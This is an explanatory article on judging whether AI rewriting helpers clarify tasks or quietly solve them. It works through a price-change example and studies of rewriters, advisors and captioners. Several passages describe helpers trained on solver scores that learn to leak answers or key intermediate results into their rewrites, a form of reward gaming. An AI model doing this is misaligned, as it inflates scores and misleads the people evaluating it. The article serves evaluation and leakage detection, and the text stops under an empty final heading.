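# How to tell whether an AI that rewrites tasks is clarifying them or solving them

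## Rewriting helpers and the two explanations of a higher score

A rewriting helper is an AI model that restates a task before a second model, the solver, attempts it. The solver reads the rewrite, either alone or alongside the original wording, and answers. Developers evaluate the helper by running the solver on a test with and without the rewrites. Each test item is a task with a reference answer, and the score is the share of items on which the solver's answer matches the reference. If the score is higher with the rewrites, the helper did something useful, but there are two possible explanations. The helper may have made the tasks easier to understand, so that the solver could do work it was already capable of, or it may have done some of the work itself and included the result in the rewrite.

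Quite different products use this arrangement. Question rewriters word a user's message more fully before a chatbot replies to it. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues tried this on real conversations that had left users dissatisfied (*Conversational User-AI Intervention*, 2025). In systems that look up documents first, passage rewriters condense or reword what the search found. Advisor models leave the task unchanged and add advice. Image captioners describe a picture for a solver that reads only text. Formal translators turn a word problem into a program or a set of logical formulas, which a computer then runs.

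### One problem, five rewrites

Even a small arithmetic problem can be rewritten in a wide range of ways. A shop cuts a price by 20 percent, then raises the new price by 20 percent, to 48. What was the original price? The cut leaves 0.8 of the price and the rise multiplies that by 1.2, so the final price is 0.96 of the original, which was therefore 48 divided by 0.96, or 50. The tempting wrong answer is 48, which comes from assuming that the two changes cancel.

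| Rewrite | Text the solver receives | Work left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences | A shop cuts a price by 20 percent. It then raises the new price by 20 percent. The price is now 48. What was the first price? | All of it |
| List of quantities | First change: down 20 percent. Second change: up 20 percent, counted on the reduced price. Final price: 48. Wanted: first price. | All of it |
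| Subgoals without values | Find what fraction of the price the cut leaves. Find what the rise does to that fraction. Then work back from 48 to the first price. | All the arithmetic |
| The 0.96 rewrite | The two changes multiply the price by 0.96. The final price is 48. What was the first price? | One division |
| The answer | The price was 50. What was the first price? | Copying |

The last rewrite is plain answer leakage, meaning that it contains the answer or results that can only be obtained by solving the task. The 0.96 rewrite is partial leakage because it supplies the step where most wrong attempts fail, though it never states the answer. The subgoals are harder to classify because choosing the steps is part of solving the task. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) allows a rewrite to name subgoals as long as it doesn't fill in their values.

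Partial leakage of this kind looks harmless. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a question rewriter called ReQueR and published examples of its output in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*. One original question asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The rewrite asks for the sum of a series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and goes up in steps of 3. Zhou and colleagues classify this as removing ambiguity, but the original already determined the endpoints, and finding them is the first step of the solution. Most of the work remains, since the solver still has to count the 33 terms and sum them to 4,950. But a solver that can sum a series and gets the endpoints wrong would benefit from this rewrite without understanding the question any better.

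### How training rewards both

The simplest helper is an existing model, used without further training. The developer asks it to make the question clearer, as Sarkar and colleagues did. Developers can also train a helper, using the solver's results as the training signal.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Putting People in LLMs’ Shoes*, trained a question rewriter this way, using automatic scores instead of human ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write 100 different rewrites of each training question. A second copy of the model, which the training left unchanged, answered the original question and every rewrite. Automatic scorers then graded the answers. On a set of medical questions, for instance, the scorers noted which facts from a required list each answer covered and which it contradicted.

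Chen and colleagues used the grades to sort the rewrites. A rewrite counted as better if its answer did at least as well as the answer to the original question on every measure and better on at least one, and as worse if the reverse held. They paired the top-ranked better rewrites with randomly drawn worse ones, which gave roughly 20,000 pairs per dataset. They then trained the rewriting model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which shifts a model's probabilities toward the preferred text in each pair and away from the other. The improvement carried over to solvers that had played no part in the training. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as solver, the score for covering the required facts on the medical test questions rose from 0.52 to 0.63.

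No step in this procedure checks the rewrite itself. If a rewritten medical question mentioned two of the required facts, the answer would probably repeat them, and the rewrite would rank higher as a result. Chen and colleagues do report some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o rated 100 original and rewritten questions on ten traits, and the trait that best predicted the scores was non-leadingness, meaning that a question does not hint at a particular answer. Answers to less leading questions contradicted the required facts less often. This correlation is reassuring, but it comes from only 100 questions, and the statistical model behind it was fitted and checked on those same questions. It is also harder to fit a long medical answer into a question than a single number.

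*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Advisor Models, a method that replaces the sorted pairs with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The advisor reads the task and writes several alternative pieces of advice. A solver that stays fixed then answers the task once with each piece of advice. A program or a judging model scores each answer, and the score becomes the reward for the advice. Training then makes advice that beat the average of its group more likely. On harder tasks, the solver makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the solver revises.

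Training the advisor made a large difference on a tax-calculation test. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8 percent alone, 52.0 percent with an untrained advisor and 76.8 percent with the trained one.

For a task with one correct answer, the reward in such a system comes down to a single line:

reward(x′) = 1 if S(x′) = a, and 0 otherwise,

where x′ is the rewrite, S(x′) is the solver's answer to it and a is the reference answer. The line has no term for who did the work. On the price item, shorter sentences earn the reward only when the solver goes on to get the arithmetic right, whereas "the price was 50" earns it nearly every time. So the reward does more than tolerate solving. Whenever the helper is able to solve the item, leaking the answer is the more dependable way to be paid. This holds even for a blind helper, one that never sees the reference answer, because it can work the answer out.

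One printed example from Asawa and colleagues contains both clarification and finished work. The task was to write a review of *Frankenstein* for a user who liked ten-word reviews. Neither model had been told this preference. After training, the advice included a target length of about 8 to 10 words, which is the kind of information a good clarification would add. It also included a sample review: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." Under the published reward formula, a solver that copied this eleven-word sample unchanged would receive 0.91 out of 1.

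Developers of similar systems have reported this problem. Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *GPS*, warn that a prompt writer trained with reinforcement learning may learn to solve the task and embed the answer in the prompt. They call this behaviour "natural" and take a point off the reward when a judging model finds the answer in the prompt. Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, in *TAPR*, noticed that their rewriter sometimes produced a response to the task along with the rewrite. Leaking can happen without any model aiming for it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes an optimiser that searched for good instructions to give a prompt writer. None of the instructions it found told the writer to copy the answer, but the optimiser overrated instructions under which the writer had leaked the answer by accident, because those scored well.

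It is less certain how much leakage raises scores. Zhou and colleagues trained ReQueR with and without a penalty for rewrites that make the reference answer suddenly easy to predict. Without the penalty, accuracy on the validation items surged early and declined later, which they read as a sign that the helper had found shortcuts. The final scores were close, though, so the score without the penalty would not on its own have been a reason for suspicion. On a set of school mathematics problems, a very small solver got 45.3 percent with no helper, 59.4 percent with the helper trained without the penalty and 61.6 percent with the helper trained with it.

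### Measuring the lift

The natural measure of a helper is its lift, the solver's accuracy with the rewrite minus its accuracy with the original wording on the same items. Using the same items lets a tester sort each one by how the solver did on it in each wording. Suppose a solver attempts 100 items twice, once in each wording.

| | Right with the rewrite | Wrong with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
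| Right with the original wording | 50 | 4 (lost) |
| Wrong with the original wording | 16 (gained) | 30 |

Accuracy is 54 percent with the original wording and 66 percent with the rewrite, a lift of 12 percentage points. The two cells for items whose result changed give the same figure, since 16 items gained minus 4 lost is 12 out of 100.

McNemar's test excludes the 80 items whose result stayed the same and computes how often a fair coin would split the other 20 at least as unevenly as 16 to 4. That happens about 1.2 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation of the higher score.

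Zhang and colleagues use the exact form of this test to compare original and rewritten problems, and their results show why the lost items should be examined separately. They compared two ways of deciding which problems to rewrite and how. In one, a model chose from the problem text alone. In the other, the same model also had a table of which kinds of rewrite had worked on which kinds of problem. Of the problems that the solvers got right in the original wording, 13.0 percent turned wrong under the first method and 1.3 percent under the second.

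The rewrite also has to be chosen before anyone grades the answers. Zhang and colleagues report an average rise of 27.6 points when they pick, for each problem, whichever version was answered correctly. Under that rule, no problem can go from right to wrong, and they rightly call the figure an upper bound. Some of the rise comes from repeated attempts alone. GPT-4o mini scored 43.7 percent on the original wordings with one try per problem, and 54.8 percent when one success in six tries was enough.

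Even a carefully measured lift does not show whether the helper is clarifying tasks or solving them. A solver might answer 48 to the price item in its original wording. Given the list of quantities, it may notice that the second 20 percent applies to the reduced price, and answer 50. The 0.96 rewrite leaves it one division to do, and the last rewrite leaves it nothing to work out. The table counts the item as gained in each case. Lost items do not separate the two explanations either, because a muddled paraphrase and a clearly stated wrong answer can both make the solver miss an item it had right. A helper that only clarifies and one that only solves could therefore each produce exactly the table above, and McNemar's test would return the same 1.2 percent for both.

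### What depends on the explanation

First, the reason for the lift determines which score better reflects the solver's ability. Each test has a construct, the ability it is meant to measure, which for the price item is reasoning with percentages. If the lift is all comprehension gain, meaning that it comes from a better understanding of what is asked, then the original wording was hiding some of the solver's ability and 66 percent is the better estimate. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion when they write that some apparent gaps in capability are gaps in presentation. If the lift comes from leakage, the extra 12 points measure the solver's ability to use a result it was given, and the 54 percent should stand.

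The credit the helper deserves also depends on which explanation is right. A helper that clarifies has a skill of its own, and the pair can do things that neither model does alone. If the helper is solving the items, the pair should be compared with the helper answering them directly. If the helper also scores 66 percent by itself, adding the solver uses more compute without raising the score.

Even where nobody suspects leakage, a rewriter can get credit for gains that come from the model answering its rewrites. Sarkar and colleagues had Llama-3-8B rewrite users' messages and then answer its own rewrites, and a judging model preferred the new replies to the original ones in 36 percent of cases. When GPT-4o answered Llama-3-8B's rewrites, the figure was 59 percent. They take this as evidence that small models can be good rewriters, but grant that part of the gain is due to GPT-4o's strength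 as a chatbot. How much is unknown, because the new replies were compared with those already in the conversation logs. Measuring the effect of rewriting would also require GPT-4o's answers to the users' original messages.

The two explanations also predict different results when the helper is weaker. Wording a task clearly takes little skill, so if comprehension explains the lift, a weaker helper that paraphrases accurately should keep most of it. If leakage explains the lift, it is limited by how well the helper can solve the tasks itself. For example, a helper must multiply 0.8 by 1.2 to write the 0.96 rewrite. A helper that wrongly treats the changes as canceling out will write that the price is unchanged overall, and the solver will answer 48.

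Without the helper, the solver's score falls back to 54 percent under either explanation. If the gain came from better comprehension, people can keep it permanently by writing the items more clearly in the first place. Clearer wording can't recover a gain that came from results the helper leaked into its rewrites, because the solver would still have to do that work itself.

The results of Asawa and colleagues show how hard it is to tell from scores alone whether a helper clarified a task or solved it. Their advisor for translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, raised GPT-4o mini from 33.1 to 45.8 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the reference translation. The same advisor raised the stronger GPT-5 only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues attribute the difference to the advice supplying knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked and GPT-5 mostly had, so at least some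 of the larger gain came from content rather than clearer wording. On competition mathematics, a small advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant gain, which they attribute to the advisor having no knowledge to add to what the solver already had. That may be right, but a weak advisor also has few answers to leak, and a solver that already handles mathematical wording well has little to gain from clearer wording. The lack of gain is therefore consistent with helpers working either by solving tasks or by clarifying them.

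## What a fair rewrite may change

Since the score cannot show whether a helper clarified a task or solved it, testers also need rules for the rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues drew up four conditions for their study of how restating a problem affects the models that solve it. They call a rewrite legal if it meets all four:

1. It keeps the meaning, including every quantity, unit, relation and assumption needed to understand the task.
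2. It keeps the constraints and the goal, so it neither adds nor drops a requirement and asks for the same thing.
3. It keeps the set of correct answers, and the type, precision and format the answer must have.
4. It leaks no answer. The helper works from the problem statement alone, without the reference answer, and inserts no intermediate results that would require solving the problem.

Small changes to the wording of the price item break the first three conditions. If the helper writes that the shop adds back 20 percent of the old price rather than the reduced one, the two changes cancel, and the answer becomes 48 instead of 50. If the helper asks for the price after the cut, the answer becomes 40. Asking for the first price "to the nearest ten" keeps 50 as the correct answer but breaks the third condition, because a solver that wrongly arrived at 48 would round it to 50 and get the mark.

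A tester can check all of this by comparing the two texts and working out both answers. The 0.96 rewrite passes this check because it keeps the meaning, the goal and the answer, and it fails only the fourth condition.

### Where restating ends and solving begins

The fourth condition covers both the source of the rewrite and its content. Withholding the reference answer ensures that the rewrite isn't copied from it. But a helper that hasn't seen the answer can still solve the problem and write down the result. To exclude that rewrite, a tester has to rely on the phrase "require solving the problem", which has no precise boundary.

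Blind helpers can insert results unasked. In *Rephrase and Respond*, an early study of rewriting, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand questions while keeping all their information. GPT-4 then answered with both versions in view. Some questions described a coin that starts heads up and two people who each flip it or leave it alone, and asked whether it was still heads up. One rewrite added that the first flip turned the coin from heads to tails, which is the result of the first of two steps. In another item, neither person flipped the coin, and the rewrite ended by asking whether its position was unchanged and still heads up, which left the solver little to do but agree.

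Every restatement involves some inference. Even to list the quantities in the price item, the helper must recognise that 48 is the final price and not the first one. "Requires solving" must therefore mean requiring more than a certain amount of inference, but the condition doesn't specify how much.

**Subgoals without values.** Zhang and colleagues allow a rewrite to list the steps of the price item if it fills in no values. Listing the steps doesn't help a solver that can't divide 48 by 0.96, but it gives a solver that assumes the two changes cancel exactly what it was missing, just as a tutor helps a pupil by naming the next step.

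Exam designers treat such help as a change to the test. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, wrote its *Functional Skills Mathematics Guidance* (2018) for a set of practical mathematics qualifications. The guidance says that questions testing problem solving should offer little guidance beyond a start point and a finish point, and should not name the mathematical process the solution needs. By that standard, the subgoals remove part of what the question tests, even with every value left blank.

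The helper could also turn the story in the price item into an equation, p × 0.8 × 1.2 = 48. Zhang and colleagues permit this kind of symbolic rewrite, but their fourth condition excludes the 0.96 rewrite. The two differ by a single multiplication, 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and both prevent the tempting wrong answer equally well.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured separately how well models write the expression for a school word problem and how well they calculate its value. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, all fairly small, either for the expression, 12 × (50/60), or for the value of an expression they supplied. When the models had to answer without writing out any steps, they were better at producing the expression than at calculating it.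 Letting them write out their steps raised accuracy on the calculation by 59 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on producing the expression by only 7 points when letters stood in for the numbers.

Reasoning in writing helps a solver least with setting up the equation, which is the step a helper takes over when it supplies one. Many tests are also meant to measure that step. The OECD includes it in the definition of mathematical literacy for PISA 2022, its international test of 15-year-olds, under the name "formulate", which means giving mathematical structure to a problem set in a real-life context. Ofqual likewise expects problem-solving questions not to present their information in mathematical form.

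A fair rewrite may make an implicit relation explicit. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each problem two to four times. If the answers kept disagreeing, the same model rewrote the problem and solved the new version once. Its instructions were to shorten the question, keep the meaning and the important numbers, and leave out answers and calculations. Lin and colleagues found that successful rewrites often stated a condition that the first attempts had overlooked, and they label these cases "hidden info".

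Their printed example concerns a convex quadrilateral with one point on each side, the four points forming a smaller quadrilateral. The model's answer was 1/2 on the original wording and 1, the correct value, on the rewrite. The rewrite spelled out that the inner figure is convex and lies inside the outer one. Both facts follow from the original, so a strict reader of the four conditions could accept them. But the rewrite also placed the points "strictly inside each side", whereas the original let them lie anywhere on the sides, corners included. This new constraint breaks the second condition, even though the correct answer is 1 in both versions.

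The price item shows how small the difference between clarifying and solving can be. A rewrite that says the second change is "counted on the reduced price" only repeats the original, which mentions "the new price". If the original had stopped at "then raises it by 20 percent", the same phrase would supply the inference that solvers who answer 48 have missed.

Most of the benefit in this study probably came from better comprehension. The helper and the solver were the same model, and Lin and colleagues also tested it without rewriting. On olympiad problems where it kept giving different answers, Qwen3-8B was right 4.1 percent of the time on a fresh attempt, and no more often when it took the most common of six answers. With one rewrite and one attempt, it was right 27.8 percent of the time. A helper that can solve only 4 percent of the problems has few correct answers to leak, though it might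 still leak a useful step from a problem it couldn't finish.

Some rewrites were harmful. In one problem, 50 people were in a football club, 60 were in a table tennis club and 70 were in at least one of the two, and the task was to find how likely a football member was to play table tennis. The rewrite dropped all three numbers. The solver, which had correctly answered 0.8 before, made up numbers and answered 1/3. Telling the helper instead to keep every detail and make implicit conditions explicit halved the share of harmful rewrites on the difficult olympiad problems, from 2.8 to 1.4 percent. The share that turned a wrong answer right fell only slightly, from 31.0 to 29.4 percent, so the benefit did not depend on shortening the text.

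The question "Was Mother Teresa born in an even month?" is ambiguous. She was born in August, which is the eighth month and has 31 days, so the answer is yes if "even" refers to the month's number and no if it refers to the number of days. When Deng and colleagues had models rephrase the same question about Abraham Lincoln, GPT-4 numbered the months from 1 to 12, while GPT-3.5 asked about a month with an even number of days. Choosing a reading can therefore determine the answer without any calculation.

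If nearly every reader would take the question one way, the helper is only restoring its meaning. If two readings are reasonable, the question has two defensible answers, and the answer key records one of them. A rewrite that picks one reading then shrinks the set of correct answers and, strictly speaking, breaks the third condition. The helper may also pick the reading for the wrong reason, because a helper trained on the solver's score will learn which interpretations match the answer key.

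One of Zhang and colleagues' success stories is close to this. In a coding task, the solver had to add a tuple to a list. It changed the existing list and failed the hidden test. With the task reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the solver returned a new list and passed. Zhang and colleagues say the task had not changed, but the rewrite pointed toward the behaviour needed to pass the test.

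A helper could instead keep the ambiguity, state both readings or ask the user. Models seldom do any of these unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but don't point out the ambiguity otherwise. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. A helper may therefore choose one reading without showing that another was possible.

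When the helper is an image captioner, an accurate description can be the answer. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what time a clock shows. A good captioner would naturally write that the hands point to 3:15. To avoid leaking the answer, it would have to describe the clock in an odd way, saying that the long hand is on the three and the short hand is a little past it.

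Gou and colleagues tried penalising captions for any solution content. Average accuracy on seven visual reasoning tests was 51.1 percent with the penalty and 52.1 percent without it, and they conclude that a strict separation does harm. The clock example is better evidence for that conclusion than these averages, because the seven scores behind the 51.1 also appear, identical to the decimal, in their results for two other training runs, so a copying error is likely.

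Captioning a picture of a clock "3:15" is fair if the question is how many minutes remain until four o'clock, because the solver still has to do the subtraction. The same caption gives away the answer if the question is what time the clock shows.

### A fixed line or one drawn for each test

Drawing the same line between clarifying and solving for every test has practical advantages. Results from different studies are comparable only if the helpers worked under the same rules. A fixed rule stops a developer from deciding, after seeing a large rise in scores, that whatever the helper supplied was never part of the test. Evaluators can also apply such a rule to the many benchmarks whose makers never stated precisely what they measure.

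No single rule handles all of these cases correctly. Banning every result the original doesn't state would exclude the 3:15 caption even when the question is about the minutes until four, while banning only final answers would allow the 0.96 rewrite. The text of a rewrite also doesn't show how much it helps, because that depends on what the solver could have worked out for itself. A strong model, for example, gains almost nothing from being told that 0.8 times 1.2 is 0.96. Measures of usable information are meant to account for this dependence on the solver.

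The alternative is to draw the line according to what each test is meant to measure (its construct). The helper may then do only work that falls outside the construct, so the verdicts on the price item change with the construct.

| Rewrite of the price item | If it tests reading | If it tests reasoning with percentages | If it tests arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
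| Subgoals without values | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| p × 0.8 × 1.2 = 48 | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| The changes multiply the price by 0.96 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| The price was 50 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

The column for reading is more realistic than it looks. People often phrase requests to a general assistant badly, so a test of how well it handles them has to include the bad phrasing. In such a test, even shortening the sentences would do part of the solver's job.

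This line has two weaknesses. Many benchmarks mix several abilities, sometimes within a single item, and a developer who is free to name the construct can choose one that suits the helper. The tester can reduce both problems by writing down, before running anything, which steps of each kind of item belong to the solver. Only the fourth condition needs this list. The first three can stay the same for every test, since a rewrite that changes the question or its correct answers is bad whatever the test measures. For a test of reasoning with percentages, the list would include deciding what each percentage applies to and combining the changes. Auditors could then check rewrites for those two steps instead of debating what "solving" means.

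### How the conditions worked in practice

Zhang and colleagues applied their conditions to 1,064 problems from eight public benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming, and set aside another 1,064 for a later test. They tested eight solvers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each solver attempted each version of a problem once, with the same instruction to reason step by step, so only the wording of the problem differed.

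The helper wrote three kinds of rewrite. *Decomposition* adds subgoals without values. *Concept Reduction* removes detail at three levels. The first removes needless story, the second lists the quantities and relations, and the third moves toward symbols. *Typed Reformulation* turns the task into a different kind of task. For example, the price item could become a verification problem, in which the solver looks for a starting price and checks that it ends at 48 after losing 20 percent and then gaining 20 percent of what is left.

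A program then checked each rewrite for missing numbers, changed units and inserted final answers. GPT-4o, which was not one of the solvers, compared the rewrite with the original for changes in meaning, constraints or answer format and for leakage. The helper tried again when a rewrite failed, and people checked samples of the results. The program would reject the 0.96 rewrite only because that rewrite drops the two 20 percent figures. If the helper kept both figures and added that together they multiply the price by 0.96, the program would miss the problem and GPT-4o would have to catch it.

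To test the audit, two annotators independently judged 240 rewrites that had passed it, 80 of each kind. They agreed on 95.0 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For Decomposition it was 1.00 and for Typed Reformulation 0.82, but for Concept Reduction it was only 0.34, even though the annotators had agreed on 73 of the 80 rewrites. Both had labelled nearly everything legal, and two people labelling at random at those rates would agree about 86.8 percent of the time:

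kappa = (0.912 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.34, before rounding the inputs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure to this effect, since rare labels inflate chance agreement. They are right, but the disagreement was also real. The agreement rate and the kappa together imply that one annotator rejected 2 of the 80 rewrites and the other rejected the same 2 plus 7 more. They therefore agreed on only 2 of the 9 rewrites that at least one annotator thought illegal. Concept Reduction is also the kind of rewrite that turns stories into symbols, where the fourth condition is hardest to apply. Decomposition has a plain rule, which allows subgoals but no values, and the annotators never disagreed about those rewrites.

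By the same arithmetic, both annotators rejected about 18 of the 240 rewrites, or 7.5 percent of a set that had already passed. Most of the 18 were Typed Reformulations. The labels don't separate the four conditions, so it is unclear how many of the 18 leaked anything. At least one published example seems to break a different condition. It turned a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of a workplace event into a policy evaluation with added detail, and a solver that had answered the original correctly got the rewrite wrong.

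### Picking the best version after scoring

The eight solvers averaged 56.0 percent on the original wordings and 83.6 percent with the best version of each problem, a rise of 27.6 points that Zhang and colleagues call an upper bound. This rise can't be read as the effect of clearer wording, because picking the best version of a problem requires marking the solver's answers to every version against the answer key.

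The choice of version can then pass the answer to the solver, even if no version contains it. Suppose one version of the price item leads the solver to 48 and another leads it to 50. A person who knows the key and selects the second version has in effect told the solver to answer 50. Selecting versions this way also raises the score of a solver that only guesses. With four options, such a solver is right 25 percent of the time on one version, but it is right on at least one of six versions 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 percent, of the time. With two options, such as "valid" and "invalid", the second figure is 98 percent.

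Zhang and colleagues ran controls for this with GPT-4o mini. In every row below except the first, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| What GPT-4o mini received | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one try | 43.7 |
| Original wording, three tries | 50.3 |
| Original wording, six tries | 54.8 |
| Original wording and five free paraphrases | 60.3 |
| Original wording and a fixed set of structured rewrites | 76.0 |

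Loose paraphrasing adds 5.5 points to the result of six tries. The structured rewrites add another 15.7 points beyond the paraphrases, so extra attempts and casual rewording don't explain all of their gain.

The gain from structured rewrites need not come from clarity. These rewrites differ from one another more than paraphrases do, and more varied wordings produce more varied answers, which gives the person choosing afterwards more chances to find a correct one. Their effects also varied within problem types. On classification problems, for example, Decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points and Typed Reformulation lowered it by 23.6. Selecting after scoring keeps the gains and discards the losses. Leaked intermediate results would also raise the 76.0, and the controls would not reveal them.

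Decomposition allows a cleaner comparison because each problem had only one such rewrite, with no others to pick from. The solvers averaged 60.5 percent with it, 4.5 points higher than with the originals. More than half of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose by 19.3 points. The other seven solvers gained 2.4 points on average, though one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7. The controls in the table were run on GPT-4o mini, so they come from a solver that responded unusually well to at least one kind of rewrite.

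### Choosing the version in advance

Choosing the rewrite before anyone scores the answers closes this channel. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 1,064 problems held in reserve. GPT-4o chose the rewrites, either with or without the table of past successes from the first set. It could also leave a problem unchanged, and did so for more than four-fifths of them. The table draws on the first set's answer key, but it is a short list of preferences by problem type, so it can't contain the answers to a thousand new problems.

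With the table, GPT-4o rewrote 199 problems, and accuracy on them rose by 11.0 points on average. Over the whole held-out set, the gain was 2.0 points. Without the table, it rewrote about as many problems, and accuracy on them fell by 5.6 points. Random choices with the same mix of rewrites gained 0.8 points. The 5.6 is approximate because the published figures for Llama 3.1 8B are inconsistent. Its accuracy reportedly fell by 6.7 points over the whole set but by only 1.0 on the one-fifth of problems that were rewritten.

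The drop from 27.6 points to 2.0 compares different problems, and a better rule for choosing might recover more. Still, a user of this system could expect the smaller number. Lin and colleagues got more out of choosing in advance. Their system decided whether to rewrite by checking only whether the model's answers agreed, not whether they were right. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8, 82.9 and 61.9 percent this way. Using the answer key to choose the best of six answers to the original wording gave 91.6, 82.6 and 59.5. The margins are small, but the system scored higher without the key, so the rewrites must have led the model to correct answers that it had not reached in six tries.

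Fixing the choice in advance does not rule out leakage inside the rewrites. Zhang and colleagues describe their helper only as a large language model, so we can't judge how many of the problems it could have solved on its own. The gains hint that it wasn't adding calculated values, since that should have helped mathematics most. Mathematics gained only 0.5 points and programming almost nothing, while logic gained 3.0. The rewrites that suited logic were mainly Decomposition and Concept Reduction, so the remaining doubt is more about whether putting an argument into symbols is part of solving it than about leaked numbers. The two annotators also had the most trouble agreeing on that question.

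## How much of the answer a rewrite carries

Classifying rewrites only as legal or illegal puts one that gives away a single step in the same category as one that gives away everything. Several measures try to use a number instead. Researchers built most of them for rationales, which are written explanations that people or models give for an answer. Rationales raise a similar problem, because a reader may predict the answer from the reasons given or just because the rationale states it.

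### Searching for the answer

The easiest check is to search the rewrite for the reference answer. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to rewriters that condense retrieved documents for a smaller model, and found the answer string in roughly 80 percent of the condensed texts. A document that answers the question will usually contain the answer, so that figure alone is not evidence of leakage. The check also needs a baseline, obtained by searching the original documents for the same string. Even when the string was already there, the rewriter may have done much of the work, because picking one name out of several pages can be most of the task.

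For the price item, the baseline is simple. The original does not contain the number 50, so its appearance in a rewrite is suspicious. But a search for "50" misses "fifty" and the 0.96 rewrite. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriter that always put the answer in different words would escape their string-level edits too. The search also produces false alarms. If the question is whether an argument is valid or invalid, every faithful rewrite contains the answer.

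*Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, uses string search only for competition problems with whole-number answers. A match counts only if the answer stands alone as a number, so 50 would not match inside 1,500.

### Asking a judge

For multiple-choice questions and logic grids, *Reasoning that Travels* uses a judging model instead, because the answer may appear as an option, a paraphrase or a completed grid. The judge flags a text only when the text states the whole answer. For the grids, a second judge records which cells the text gets right for the first time. Counting these cells gives a simple measure of partial leakage, but it can understate the leakage because three filled cells may determine all the others.

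Most tasks have no cells to count, but a tester can divide the rewrite into claims. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) does this for models that forecast past events whose outcomes may be in their training data. The method checks each claim in a model's reasoning for leakage and gives it a weight based on its Shapley value, the claim's average effect on the prediction across the orders in which the claims could be added. In the 0.96 rewrite, the claim that the two changes multiply the price by 0.96 would probably get most of the weight. The judge would still have to decide whether that claim counts as solving.

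People don't make this decision reliably either. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked three annotators per item whether a rationale for a multiple-choice question leaked the answer. The rationales came from two collections, CoS-E and the more carefully written ECQA. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.30 for CoS-E and 0.26 for ECQA. It rose to 0.73 when annotators instead guessed the answer from the rationale and the options, without seeing the question.

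The two methods gave similar totals. Annotators judged that 43.3 percent of the CoS-E rationales and 83.3 percent of the ECQA rationales leaked the answer, and they guessed the answer from 43 and 78 percent, respectively. The samples were small (120 and 100 items) and not identical. Still, the higher agreement on the guessing task is a good reason to test what readers can do with a text instead of asking their opinion of it.

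### Showing a reader only the rewrite

Researchers can also run this guessing test on models. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a small language model, to choose answers from human-written rationales alone. It scored 97.7 percent on e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 84.8 percent on a three-option version of CoS-E. Their other results imply that a reader given only the question scored about 91 and 69 percent, so the rationale predicted the answer better than the question did.

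A rationale that gives away the answer can also add relevant information. For a CoS-E question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee, the rationale includes the fact that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, which also reveals the answer. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand. About 45 percent only leaked the answer, 7 percent leaked it and added background knowledge, 5 percent only added background knowledge, and the rest did neither.

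This test does not work for rewrites as it stands. A reader who sees a rationale without its question has to guess the answer, but a rewrite is a complete task that the reader can solve. If the price item is rewritten in shorter sentences, a competent reader will work out the answer, 50, and the test will wrongly count that as leakage.

One remedy is to delete the final question from the rewrite and give the reader a set of possible answers to choose from. "The price was 50" would still lead the reader to choose 50, while the shorter sentences would help it much less. Another is to use a reader that cannot solve the task, because it is too weak or must answer immediately without working. In both cases, the baseline is the same reader's accuracy on the original wording under the same conditions.

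### Adding the rewrite to the original

A finer measure shows the reader the original task in both conditions and adds the text in one of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues use this difference as their measure of rationale quality:

rationale quality = accuracy(task and rationale) − accuracy(task alone).

Human rationales raised accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI, and by 21.3 and 19.1 points on two versions of CoS-E. Rationales written by models lowered it. On the same three datasets, in order, accuracy fell by 0.9, 6.2 and 6.1 points when one model produced the answer and the rationale together, and by 1.6, 12.1 and 12.8 points when a model wrote the rationale without first committing to an answer. The readers had learned from human rationales, which nearly always point to the right answer, so they may have relied too much on the models' rationales.

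Applied to a rewrite shown beside the original, rationale quality is just the lift, and it has the same weakness.

### Why the answer adds no information

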